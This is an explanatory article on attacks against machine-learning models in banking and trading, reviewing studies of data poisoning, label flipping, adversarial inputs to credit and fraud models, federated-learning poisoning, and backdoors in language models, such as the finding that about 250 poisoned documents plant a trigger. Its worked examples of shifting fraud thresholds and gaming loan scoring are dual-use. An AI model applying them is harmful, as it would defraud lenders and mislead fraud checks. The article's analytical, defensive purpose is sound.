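# Attacks on machine-learning models in banking and financial markets

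## How finance uses machine learning and where an attacker can reach it

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rules from past examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Banks use these models to estimate whether a borrower will repay or whether a card payment is fraudulent. Trading firms use them to forecast prices and decide when to send orders. An attack on a model is an attempt to make it produce a wrong answer, or to profit from an answer the attacker can predict.

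An attacker can usually influence a financial model without breaking into anything, because outsiders supply data that it uses. Loan applicants fill in the forms, shoppers and merchants create the payment records, and anyone with a brokerage account can place orders that a rival's trading program will take in as data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against financial AI, observes that adversaries in finance often work through legitimate channels like these. Security researchers use the term "attack surface" for all the points where an outsider can influence what a system takes in or does.

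### One loan and one trade

Suppose a person applies online for a £12,000 car loan. The lender collects the form (income, job, address), a credit file from a credit bureau, and perhaps some "alternative data", such as the cash flow through the applicant's current account. The applicant controls the form, other lenders and utility companies supply most of the credit file, and the applicant's habits shape the account data. A mistake or a lie by any of them reaches the lender looking like any other data.

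The model that receives these numbers was trained some months earlier. The lender took, say, 200,000 old loans, marked each as repaid or defaulted, and ran an algorithm to search for the rule that best separates the two groups. A common choice is gradient boosting, which adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Past borrowers shaped the training data through their applications and repayments. If the lender bought some of the data or the model itself, the vendor and its suppliers also shaped the model.

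For the new applicant, the model returns a 3.8% chance of default. The lender approves anything below 5%, declines anything above 12% and sends the rest to a loan officer, so this loan is approved without human review. Some banks already work this way. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes models that approve or decline new requests and requests for higher limits, mostly for credit cards and car loans. No outsider takes part in the calculation at this step, but the applicant learns the outcome, and each outcome reveals a little about where the lender sets its cutoffs.

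A few years later, the borrower has repaid or defaulted, and the lender adds the loan to the training set for the next version of the model. Declined applications are never added, because nobody finds out whether those applicants would have repaid. The model's past decisions therefore determine which loans its successor learns from, and a borrower who was approved through deception influences the new model too. Card payments go through the same process much faster. The fraud model has a fraction of a second to pass or block a payment, and the label arrives weeks later, if the cardholder disputes the charge.

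Now the trade. A firm runs a model that forecasts a share's price ten seconds ahead. Its main raw material is the limit order book, an exchange's list of waiting buy and sell orders, with their prices and sizes. A very small one might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | £100.02 | 500 |
| Sell | £100.01 | 300 |
| Buy | £100.00 | 400 |
| Buy | £99.99 | 600 |

The lowest asking price is £100.01 and the highest bid is £100.00. Nothing trades until someone accepts a waiting price. If the firm's program now buys 500 shares at once, it gets the 300 offered at £100.01 and another 200 at £100.02, paying £100.014 on average. The purchase raises the lowest asking price to £100.02, and everyone watching the order book can see the change.

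Many forecasting models use the balance between buy and sell orders as a signal. Here 1,000 shares wait to buy and 800 to sell, so the imbalance (the difference divided by the total) is 200/1,800, or about 0.11. If one trader adds an order to buy 1,800 shares at £99.99, the imbalance rises to 2,000/3,600, or about 0.56. No shares have changed hands, and the trader can usually cancel the order a moment later. Spoofing is the practice of placing orders that one intends to cancel, to give a false picture of supply or demand.

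In the market, outsiders supply nearly all of the live input. They also supplied nearly all of the training data, since the firm trained its model on months of recorded order books. Some programs also take in news and social-media posts, so publishers and anonymous account holders supply input too. Retraining can be much quicker than at the lender because the label, whether the price rose, is available ten seconds after the forecast and needs no manual work. The firm can retrain overnight on a day's record that includes other traders' reactions to its own orders.

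### What the attacker touches

The two stories have the same skeleton, and a little notation makes it easier to see where an attack enters. Call the training set $D$, a list of past cases $x_i$ with known outcomes $y_i$. Training searches for the parameters $\theta$, the numbers inside the model, that make the total error smallest:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

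Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for case $i$, and $\ell$ measures how wrong that prediction is. In use, the model makes a prediction $f_{\theta^{*}}(x)$ for a new case $x$, and the firm takes an action $a$ based on it. The action earns a profit $R(a, m)$, which depends on the state of the market $m$, including what everyone else is doing.

Data poisoning is an attack on $D$. The attacker corrupts the examples the firm uses to train or retrain the model, so training produces the wrong $\theta^{*}$.

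In an adversarial-input attack, the attacker changes an input $x$ to $x + \delta$, often slightly, so that the model gives the wrong output, without changing the trained model itself. Laboratory studies usually limit the size of $\delta$. In finance it is more natural to limit its cost or require it to be plausible, because altered accounts must still add up, and an order in the order book may execute and cost its owner money.

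In strategy exploitation, the attacker predicts the action $a$ and trades so that $m$ is unfavourable when the action comes. The training data and the live input are both genuine, and the model does what its designers intended. For example, if a fund always buys a certain share in the last minutes of the month, other traders can buy it beforehand and sell it to the fund at a higher price.

These definitions can overlap. A fake order is an adversarial input, and it also becomes poisoned data if the firm later retrains its model on that day's records. A trader might also place a real order, willing to have it filled but expecting a rival's algorithm to react. This falls somewhere between altering an input and exploiting a strategy, and it differs from spoofing in the trader's intent.

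Zeng and colleagues instead group attacks by three stages in a financial model's life: training and updating; deployment and inference (using the finished model to make predictions); and operation, monitoring and feedback. They place poisoning in the first stage and adversarial inputs in the second. The third covers attacks on the workflow around the model, such as deepfakes that defeat identity checks, and prompt injection, which is text planted in a language model's input that tries to replace its instructions.

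The map is most useful for thinking about how long an attack lasts. A doctored loan application affects one decision, while a poisoned training record can affect every decision until somebody retrains the model without it. The stages can overlap, since a deepfake held up to a camera is also a live input. The map leaves out strategy exploitation because the survey covers attacks that exploit learning and inference, and a trader who merely anticipates an algorithm interferes with neither. Zeng and colleagues also included only studies with a stated threat and supporting evaluation evidence, so the map shows which attacks researchers have demonstrated or analysed. It doesn't show how often these attacks happen to real banks.

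### What the attacker knows

An attack's difficulty depends heavily on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know these and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs.

In practice, an attacker who has a model's parameters can learn far more about it than one who doesn't. Suppose a credit model uses 20 numerical inputs. Someone with the parameters can calculate how far the score moves when each input changes. Someone who can see only the score has to submit a baseline application and then 20 more, each with one input changed, and the results describe the model only near that one applicant. Real lenders often return just a yes or a no, which carries far less information than a score, and every query is a loan application with a name attached and probably a credit check.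 Criminals can learn somewhat more from fraud models, since someone with many stolen cards gets many answers. A trading model returns nothing directly, so an outsider sees only anonymous orders and has to guess which program sent them.

White-box results are therefore best read as an upper limit on what an ordinary outsider could do. They are closer to what insiders and vendors could do, and they also apply when a firm builds on a model whose parameters anyone can download.

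An attacker without access to the target model can train a substitute on similar data, mount a white-box attack on the substitute, and then use the resulting input against the target. This relies on transfer, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another. Attacks transfer because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to have similar boundaries between "approve" and "decline", or "rise" and "fall". Zeng and colleagues list transfer as the route by which outsiders could manipulate proprietary trading and fraud systems. Its success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, so the key figure in any transfer study is the drop in the attack's success rate from the substitute to the target.

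### How many firms use these models, and how many let them decide

Headline adoption figures do not distinguish firms that use AI somewhere from firms whose models act unaided, though the two are very different targets. The most recent large count in Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published on 26 October and conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct. The technology news site DIGIT reported in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI. The figure was 75% in 2024, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, and that the results describe participating firms and not the whole sector.

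AI that acts independently is much rarer. The regulators asked the 105 firms that completed the full survey detailed questions about AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks over several steps. According to DIGIT, 80% of these firms had agents that support decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

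A conventional fraud model that blocks a payment in a fraction of a second acts without a human check, but it is probably not an "agent" in the survey's sense, so that 2% is not the share of firms where a model decides alone. The previous survey, in 2024, covered all types of AI use. The Stack reported in *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* that 55% of use cases in that survey involved some degree of automated decision-making, and 2% were fully autonomous. These are percentages of use cases, so neither can be converted into a share of firms.

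Evidence on individual uses is patchier, and it is best for fraud detection. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms. A chart of the survey's results in the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) shows that 64% of firms used AI for fraud detection or planned to. Only optimising internal processes had a higher share, at 72%. The chart combines current and planned use, so the share already using AI for fraud detection was presumably lower.

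In April 2025 the Bank of England judged that the use of AI in credit risk management was, taken as a whole, "still in its infancy", although some lenders already used gradient boosting to screen applicants, score them and set prices. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, in which 299 of the 300 banks used AI in credit and risk decisions. FT Longitude carried out that research with SAS and Microsoft, both of which sell AI products to banks. The two statements can both be true, because the Bank was judging how far British lenders had got some eighteen months earlier, while the 299 includes banks using any AI, generative or predictive, anywhere in credit or risk work. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that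 definitions of AI vary widely between authorities, and that some authorities have none.

Neither body gives a comparable percentage for trading. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board described systematic trading firms and large asset managers as early adopters of machine learning, but found "little evidence" that anyone used generative AI for fully autonomous trading. A year earlier, the Bank of England had reported that established techniques such as decision trees improve the forecasts that feed rule-based trading programs, and that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely deployed. An attacker can still target a program that trades automatically on a machine-learned forecast, even if no AI agent is involved. These surveys cover only financial firms, so they leave out private investors who let a language model trade for them.

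### What machine learning adds to older risks

People deceived financial systems long before those systems used machine learning. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so money launderers have for decades split larger sums into deposits below that amount. Borrowers overstated their incomes to loan officers who worked from paper scorecards, and spoofers misled human traders. A fixed rule is in one respect easier to evade than a learned model, because anyone can look up a published threshold. Outsiders cannot look up a learned model's decision boundary, and much of it is unknown even to the model's owner. In the 2024 survey, about half the firms told the Bank of England that they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used. An error in such a model can therefore go unnoticed until someone finds a way to profit from it.

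Fast automated decisions remove a human check that used to catch crude deceptions. Zeng and colleagues describe chains in which a model's output directly triggers a blocked payment, an approved loan or a rebalanced portfolio, leaving little opportunity for a person to intervene. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record an observation by members of the advisory group, which brings together firms and experts, that a human in the loop "may not be practical in all contexts". This is the members' view, not the Bank's.

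The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank whose AI agent looks for emerging fraud patterns and proposes new detection rules. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the fraud team must approve each rule it proposes before it takes effect. This approval is a safeguard, but the rules are based on transactions that outsiders created, and a reviewer would have to examine those transactions to notice if somebody had staged them.

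Retraining can prolong the effects of an attack if the model learns from bad records the attacker has planted. Continuous updating is still a minority practice, which limits the danger. In a survey reported by IT-Online, 36% of banks continuously retrain or update their models. Staff at a bank that retrains once a year have months to find a bad record before it does any damage. But only 19% of the surveyed banks monitor in real time for drift, the gradual loss of a model's accuracy as the data changes, so a slow corruption could go unnoticed at many of them.

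Buying models and data from vendors exposes firms to still more outsiders. In the 2026 survey, according to DIGIT, third parties supplied 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms classed as highly material, up from 33% and 35% two years before. Legal 500 reported that 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms for the highly material ones. Even though a contract can settle who pays for a corrupted model, the bank still has to detect the corruption.

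The same suppliers also serve many firms. Three companies accounted for 54% of the reported relationships with providers of model APIs, the connections through which a firm sends requests to a model that someone else runs, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Shared models make attacks easier to transfer, since an attacker who has studied one customer's system has partly studied the next one's. They can also cause harm without an attacker. The Bank of England warned that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many lenders to misjudge the same risk, and that trading firms with similar AI strategies could build up similar positions and respond to a shock in the same way. It is hard to say how similar the models at different firms are. When the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025, few of the 28 authorities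 that replied collected any data on market correlations that AI might cause.

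## Poisoning the data from which a model learns

To poison a training set well, an attacker has to work out in advance what the firm's training will make of the bad records, so the problem has two levels. On the lower level, the firm fits its model to whatever data it has. On the upper level, the attacker picks the records that will do the most harm once the firm has done so. If $D$ is the clean training set and $P$ is the set of records the attacker adds, the attacker's problem is

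$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{C}} A\big(\theta^{*}(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*}(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D \cup P} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training with the bad records included. $A$ measures the harm the attacker wants to cause, such as the model's average error or the number of frauds it misses. $\mathcal{C}$ contains the records the attacker can get into the data. An attacker who changes existing records instead of adding new ones solves the same problem with an altered $D$.

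Attackers usually can't find the best set of changes to the training data, because they have to train a model to test each candidate set. Someone who wants to relabel 100 records out of 10,000 could choose from more than $10^{241}$ sets. But an attacker rarely needs the best one. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) studies points inserted into the training data of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Its eight test datasets include one on the daily direction of the S&P 500 share index. It uses a local solver, which looks for a good answer without guaranteeing the best, to find out whether poisoning substantially degrades the model. The inserted points can take any values between the minimum and maximum of each input, so an effective point need not resemble a day that could occur in a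 real market.

### A fraud threshold worked by hand

A simple fraud model might have a single input, the payment amount. If legitimate payments in the training data average $50 and fraudulent ones average $250, the model flags anything above the midpoint, $150. If 10% of the records labelled legitimate are really $250 frauds, the average of the "legitimate" group becomes 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $250 = $70, and the threshold rises to $160. At 30%, the average is $110 and the threshold is $180, so a thief can take $175 at a time without being flagged.

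More generally, if a share $p$ of the "legitimate" group consists of payments of $a$ dollars, the threshold is

$$t = \frac{50 + p(a - 50) + 250}{2} = 150 + \frac{p(a-50)}{2}$$

The formula represents the firm's training, and the attacker chooses $p$ and $a$. Larger payments raise the threshold more efficiently. If 10% of the group were $1,000 payments, the threshold would rise to $197.50, which is higher than if 30% were $250 payments. But a $1,000 payment is conspicuous in a group that averages $50, and $\mathcal{C}$ represents limits of this sort.

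These shares are far higher than ordinary mistakes would produce. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) tested an attack on 284,807 card payments, of which only 0.2% were frauds. If a bank with that fraud rate missed half its frauds, about 0.1% of its "legitimate" records would be false, and the threshold above would rise by ten cents. Real fraud models are more exposed than this in one respect, because a model made of decision trees draws many small boundaries instead of one. A few false records can therefore change its decision about an unusual kind of payment, even though they barely affect any average.

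### False labels

Label flipping changes recorded outcomes, for example from "defaulted" to "repaid", without changing the inputs. Which labels the attacker flips can matter a great deal. *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, Edinburgh Napier University, 2022) describes an attack on a network that forecasts Google's share price. The network was convolutional, meaning that it slid small filters along the price series to pick out patterns. It took in 30 days of price changes and returned "buy" or "sell", and the right answer depended on the price two weeks later. The researchers trained it on daily prices from 2006 to 2014 and tested it on prices from then to 2018.

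The attacker first trains a clean network and simulates trading on every 30-day window in the training data. They then swap the buy and sell labels on the least profitable 10% of windows and train a new network on the altered data. In the trading simulation, the attack turned a profit of $2,748 into a loss of $915. Accuracy fell only slightly, according to a chart by Gallagher and colleagues, who don't give a figure. Every wrong call lowers accuracy by the same amount, but its effect on profit depends on how far the price moves, and the attacker had chosen the windows by profit. A firm that monitored only accuracy might have missed the damage.

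Those dollar figures make the size of the effect look more certain than it is. The test covers one share, and training starts from random weights, which can change the results a lot. The clean network's loss, the error that training tries to minimise, was 2.65 in this experiment and 4.95 in the study's other experiments. Gallagher and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining from new random weights. Poisoning raised the loss from 2.65 to 5.8, a rise of 3.15, which is not much more than the gap of 2.3 between the two clean networks. It would take many repeated runs to tell how much of the lost profit came from the flipped labels.

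The same study also tried two gradient attacks. These are adversarial inputs and not poisoning, because they alter the prices that a finished network takes in. The fast gradient sign method calculates, for each of the 30 inputs, which direction of change would increase the error, and moves every input by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

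When $\varepsilon$ was set to the average daily price change, about 4.5, the loss rose from 4.95 to 18.72. Accuracy dropped sharply, but this is again shown only in charts without stated figures. A variant altered only one day in each window, by up to 10.4, and did roughly half as much damage to profits. For either attack, someone would need to know the network's parameters and move Google's actual share price, which other investors might push back. Label flipping requires only access to the training data and no trades, so Gallagher and colleagues consider it much more cost-effective.

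The harm done by random flipping is less clear. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) flipped 5% of the fraud labels in a dataset of 1,000,000 insurance claims and trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They report that the share of frauds the model caught fell from 88% to 47%. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that random flipping can do damage comparable to a targeted attack.

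But the study is weak evidence of how much poisoning reduces fraud detection. Its reported figures cannot all be right. A model that catches 47% of frauds and wrongly flags 2.8% of honest claims would reach the reported accuracy of 74.5% only if about 45% of claims were fraudulent. About 93% of the flagged claims would then be real frauds, but Kure and colleagues report 38%. They also describe splitting the data into training and test sets after the poisoning, so some of the labels used to grade the model may have been false.

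### Altered features and inserted records

An attacker can also falsify the inputs and leave the labels correct. In the fraud example, changing the recorded amount of 10% of the legitimate payments from $50 to $250 gives the same $160 threshold as the mislabelled frauds did. To do this, the attacker needs access further up the supply chain, at a payment processor or data vendor, or inside the firm's own systems.

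As a financial example, Zeng and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alfeld, Zhu and Barford on forecasting natural-gas prices. The model forecasts each price as a weighted sum of recent prices and uses its own forecasts as inputs for later dates, so a small change to the recorded prices carries through to later forecasts. With changes limited to 10% in total, the attacker could create a spike or a dip on a chosen date. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the attack is closer to an adversarial input, although Zeng and colleagues class it as poisoning. It would become poisoning if the firm later refitted the weights to the altered prices.

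Inserted records are new cases, and they can be genuine. A real $250 purchase that nobody disputes raises the fraud threshold just as much as a mislabelled fraud. Kühlem, Otten and colleagues tested insertion on a public dataset of health-insurance claims in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a study led by staff at the German insurer Debeka. They trained a gradient-boosting model and a neural network to predict how much each customer would claim. Then they invented customers with low claims. One was a 20-year-old accountant in York who smokes and has heart disease, with a recorded claim of 12,645 in a dataset where claims run up to 63,770.

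Adding that one record to about 11,000 others halved the forecast for that customer. The models' overall error barely changed, even when the researchers added 30 copies. Much of the drop in the forecast is probably due to memorisation, at least in the neural network, whose typical error was about 290 on its training records and about 2,100 on new ones. To profit from the attack at scale, an attacker would also need the planted pattern (here the disease, the city and the job) to lower the forecast for other customers who share it. The study's other dataset concerned vehicle-insurance fraud, and Kühlem and colleagues report that the attacks worked well on one dataset and poorly on the other.

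A broker might carry out such an attack, since cheaper premiums sell more policies and may earn the broker a higher bonus. A large insurer also has many local branches that enter data. But dropping duplicate records, a routine cleaning step, can defeat an attack that relies on identical copies. If the pattern is a rarely seen city, for example, the insurer may also discard the column that contains it. Customers who lie about their age to match a planted record risk having their contract voided.

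An attacker may also want to make a model discriminate. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes an attack that inserts records to make a classifier treat one group unfairly. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies the evidence from each input, it proves that adding a record with a given profile and outcome raises the model's score for that outcome and lowers its score for the opposite one. Such an attack could expose a lender to a discrimination case as well as bad loans.

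### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule planted in training that changes a model's output only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) contrasts this with label flipping, which researchers mostly use to study a general loss of performance. A backdoored model can stay accurate on ordinary data. If $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the output the attacker wants, training should give

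$$f_{\theta^{*}}(x) \approx f_{\text{clean}}(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f_{\theta^{*}}(T(x)) = y_t$$

Tajalli and colleagues build their trigger by training their own model on the data and then searching for one set of changes that moves almost any record towards the target label while keeping the record's values close to common ones. They apply those changes to a small share of the training records and give these the target label. The victim then trains a model on the altered data.

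On the card-payment data, with 1% of the records poisoned, the trigger worked more than 99% of the time on all four types of model tested, and accuracy on ordinary payments was essentially unchanged. These results are thin evidence that the attack could get stolen cards past a fraud check. About 99.8% of the payments are legitimate, so a model that ignored the trigger would still label nearly all of them legitimate. The reported success rate for making a model label payments legitimate, 99.86% in one case, also cannot come from the frauds alone. The dataset holds only about 570 frauds, and a single failure among 570 would lower the rate to 99.82%. The test probably included payments that would have passed without the trigger.

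The trigger did work in the opposite direction. It made ordinary payments look fraudulent, which would let someone disrupt a bank's business. However, the poisoned records would outnumber the genuine frauds about five to one, raising the fraud rate in the training data from 0.2% to about 1.2%.

The study's bank-marketing dataset is a better test because its two outcomes are almost equally common. With 1% of the records poisoned, the trigger worked 94% to 95% of the time on a gradient-boosting model, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Tajalli and colleagues had designed the trigger on a different type of model, so the attack also transferred from one type to another. They assume the attacker has full access to the training data, which fits an insider or a dishonest vendor much better than an ordinary customer.

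### A fixed number of documents

How many records an attacker must poison depends on whether success requires a fixed number or a fixed share of the training data. For language models, the best evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

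With 250 poisoned documents in their training text, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked equally well on both. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the model learned the backdoor.

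By contrast, making 10% of the records false moves the fraud threshold by $10 whether the bank has a thousand records or a million. The trigger probably explains the difference. Each legitimate $50 payment brings the average back down, but clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to change what the model has learned about it.

None of these experiments involved a bank or a financial task. A gibberish backdoor could make a bank's language model unusable, but it could not make the model approve a loan, and more complex behaviour may take more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. A bank would normally buy a model that has been through those later stages. The figure of 250 documents does not carry over to the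 models that score loans and payments. Tajalli and colleagues set the amount of poison as a percentage of each dataset, so their results cannot show whether a fixed number would be enough. After the language-model result, however, banks can no longer assume that a huge training set protects a model by its size alone.

### How bad records get in

Outsiders rarely have the free access to training data that most of these experiments assume. Their simplest way to poison the data is to commit fraud that goes undetected. If a cardholder overlooks a fraudulent payment and never disputes it, the payment goes into the next training set labelled as legitimate. The problem is worse with money laundering, because often nobody in the transaction has a reason to complain, so a missed case may stay mislabelled indefinitely.

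*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) studies a related attack. An attacker who knows the model's parameters redirects transactions to other accounts to mislead a model that detects money laundering in a payment network. This happens after training, so it is not poisoning. It would become poisoning if the bank missed those transfers and then trained its next model on them as clean data, but the experiment does not measure this.

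Attackers can also poison datasets that others buy or download. The transferred trigger of Tajalli and colleagues suits this route because the attacker doesn't need to know what kind of model whoever uses the dataset will train.

Language models learn from web text that anyone can write. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. A bank that builds on a pre-trained model can therefore inherit a backdoor from text the bank has never seen. False news that a model reads when it makes a decision is a separate attack, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

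### Models that several banks train together

Federated learning lets several banks train a shared model, for fraud detection say, without pooling their customers' records. Each bank trains the current model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the parameters, $\Delta_k$. In the basic version, the server adds up the changes, weighting each bank by its share of the records, $w_k$:

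$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_k w_k \Delta_k$$

The server cannot check the data behind any $\Delta_k$, because the arrangement is meant to keep that data private. A dishonest member, or a criminal who controls a member's systems, can corrupt the local records or send an invented $\Delta_k$. Researchers call the second method model poisoning.

A member with a small share of the training data achieves little by flipping labels. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which uses images rather than financial data, the attack failed unless the malicious members relabelled most of the target class. When one member in ten was malicious, it held only 31 of the 1,381 training images in that class.

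Invented changes are more powerful. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2024 attack by Xie and colleagues in which malicious members push the model in the same direction every round. A push of 0.01 per round adds up to 1 after 100 rounds, while honest members' errors of the same size, in random directions, would typically add up to only about 0.1. On five benchmarks, the attack reduced the shared model's accuracy to that of random guessing, even when the server used rules meant to limit the influence of unusual changes.

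Zeng and colleagues also report an attack on credit data. In vertical federated learning, the members hold different facts about the same customers. A lender might know who defaulted, while a partner knows only how those people spend. Chen and colleagues (2024) tested an attack by a partner who cannot see the defaults. During training, the partner receives signals about how to adjust its part of the model. The size of these signals differs between the rare outcome and the common one, so the partner can guess who defaulted. On loan data from the American platform LendingClub and on a second credit dataset, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time, and the model ranked borrowers as well as before. This was a laboratory test, but an attacker without access to the labels is more realistic than one with full control of the data.

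### What retraining does to the damage

Suppose the bank with the $150 threshold has one month in which 30% of its "legitimate" records are $250 frauds. If it retrains on the last twelve months, all of equal size, the false records make up 2.5% of the "legitimate" group and raise the threshold to $152.50. After a year, they drop out of the training data. If the bank keeps all its history, the effect shrinks with every new month but never disappears.

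In this simple model, the damage from a raised threshold mostly fades unless the attacker keeps adding to it. With the threshold at $160, thieves can take $155 at a time, and the frauds that nobody reports are recorded as legitimate. These records could in principle hold the threshold at $160, but they would have to make up 19% of the legitimate group, because a $155 record raises the average much less than a $250 one.

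Poisoning that makes a group of applicants look risky to a credit model can have longer-lasting effects than poisoning that makes a group look safe. When a poisoned model approves bad borrowers, they default, and the next model learns from those defaults to avoid similar applicants. Applicants who are wrongly declined never receive the loan, so there is no repayment record to correct the model.

Training a new model from scratch removes the damage from poisoning if the firm has deleted the bad records, which is easier if it recorded where each one came from. A model that continues from the old parameters starts with the damage. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a language model switch from English to German, then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They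 compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

An attacker can also add a few bad records in every round of retraining. In a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues, which Zeng and colleagues summarise, the model's error rate was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. The data were artificial, so a lender can infer little from the timing about its own models. Still, a firm that compared each new model only with the previous one would have seen almost nothing wrong for the first ten rounds.

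## Altering the inputs of credit, fraud and identity models

Data poisoning has no effect until the firm trains on the bad records. An attacker who alters a live input takes the model as it stands and may need only one wrong answer. If the model refuses an applicant with features $x$, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces an approval:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_\theta(x + \delta) = \text{approve}, \quad x + \delta \in \mathcal{X}$$

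Here $\mathcal{X}$ contains the inputs a lender could plausibly receive, and $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, the size is the largest change to any one feature. With $p = 0$, it is the number of features changed, which suits an applicant who can lie about only one or two things.

### A refusal worked by hand

Suppose a linear credit model uses income, existing debt and time in the current job. All three are standardised, which means the model measures them in standard deviations from the average borrower. With a constant $b$, the score is

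$$s = 0.8\,x_{\text{income}} - 1.2\,x_{\text{debt}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{job}} + b$$

and the lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more. One applicant scores −0.3, so the lender refuses.

If the applicant moves all three features by 0.12 in the favourable direction, the higher income adds 0.096 to the score, the lower debt adds 0.144 and the longer time in the job adds 0.060. The total, 0.3, is exactly enough to reach the pass mark. An applicant who can change only the time in the job has to move it by 0.6, five times as far.

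*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) analysed LendingClub loan records, which allow a rough conversion of these numbers into dollars. The average borrower in the records earned about $74,200, with a standard deviation of about $61,600. A move of 0.12 standard deviations is therefore about $7,400 of extra income. An applicant who could change only income would need a move of 0.375 standard deviations, or about $23,100.

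The fast gradient sign method, which Gallagher and colleagues used against a share-price model, finds the 0.12 solution automatically. In a linear model the favourable direction for each feature never changes, so one step is enough. In a neural network it can change along the way. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, recalculates the directions after each one, and pulls back any feature that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value:

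$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Both methods calculate a new change for each applicant, unlike the universal perturbations that researchers have tried on price models.

Small changes add up when a model has many inputs. With $n$ features and an average absolute weight of $m$, moving each feature by $\varepsilon$ shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. In their survey, Zeng and colleagues credit this explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the gradient-sign method. The credit model above has three features, and each must move by 0.12. In a model with 100 features and the same average weight, each would have to move by only 0.0036 for the same shift, and an image classifier may have 150,000 inputs. This is why an attack on an image can be invisible to a person, while a lie on a short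 loan form usually has to be big enough for a loan officer to notice.

### Why a loan application is not an image

Someone attacking an image classifier can usually change any pixel, and no rule says that one pixel must agree with another. On a loan application, the applicant can't change the fields that come from a credit bureau. Other fields have to agree with each other. For a loan of $L$ at a monthly interest rate $r$ over $t$ months, the monthly instalment must be

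$$\frac{L\, r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

A £12,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of £398.57. If an attack changes the loan amount to £10,000 but not the instalment, the record is inconsistent, because the instalment should now be £332.14. The lender's software could reject the record before the model scores it.

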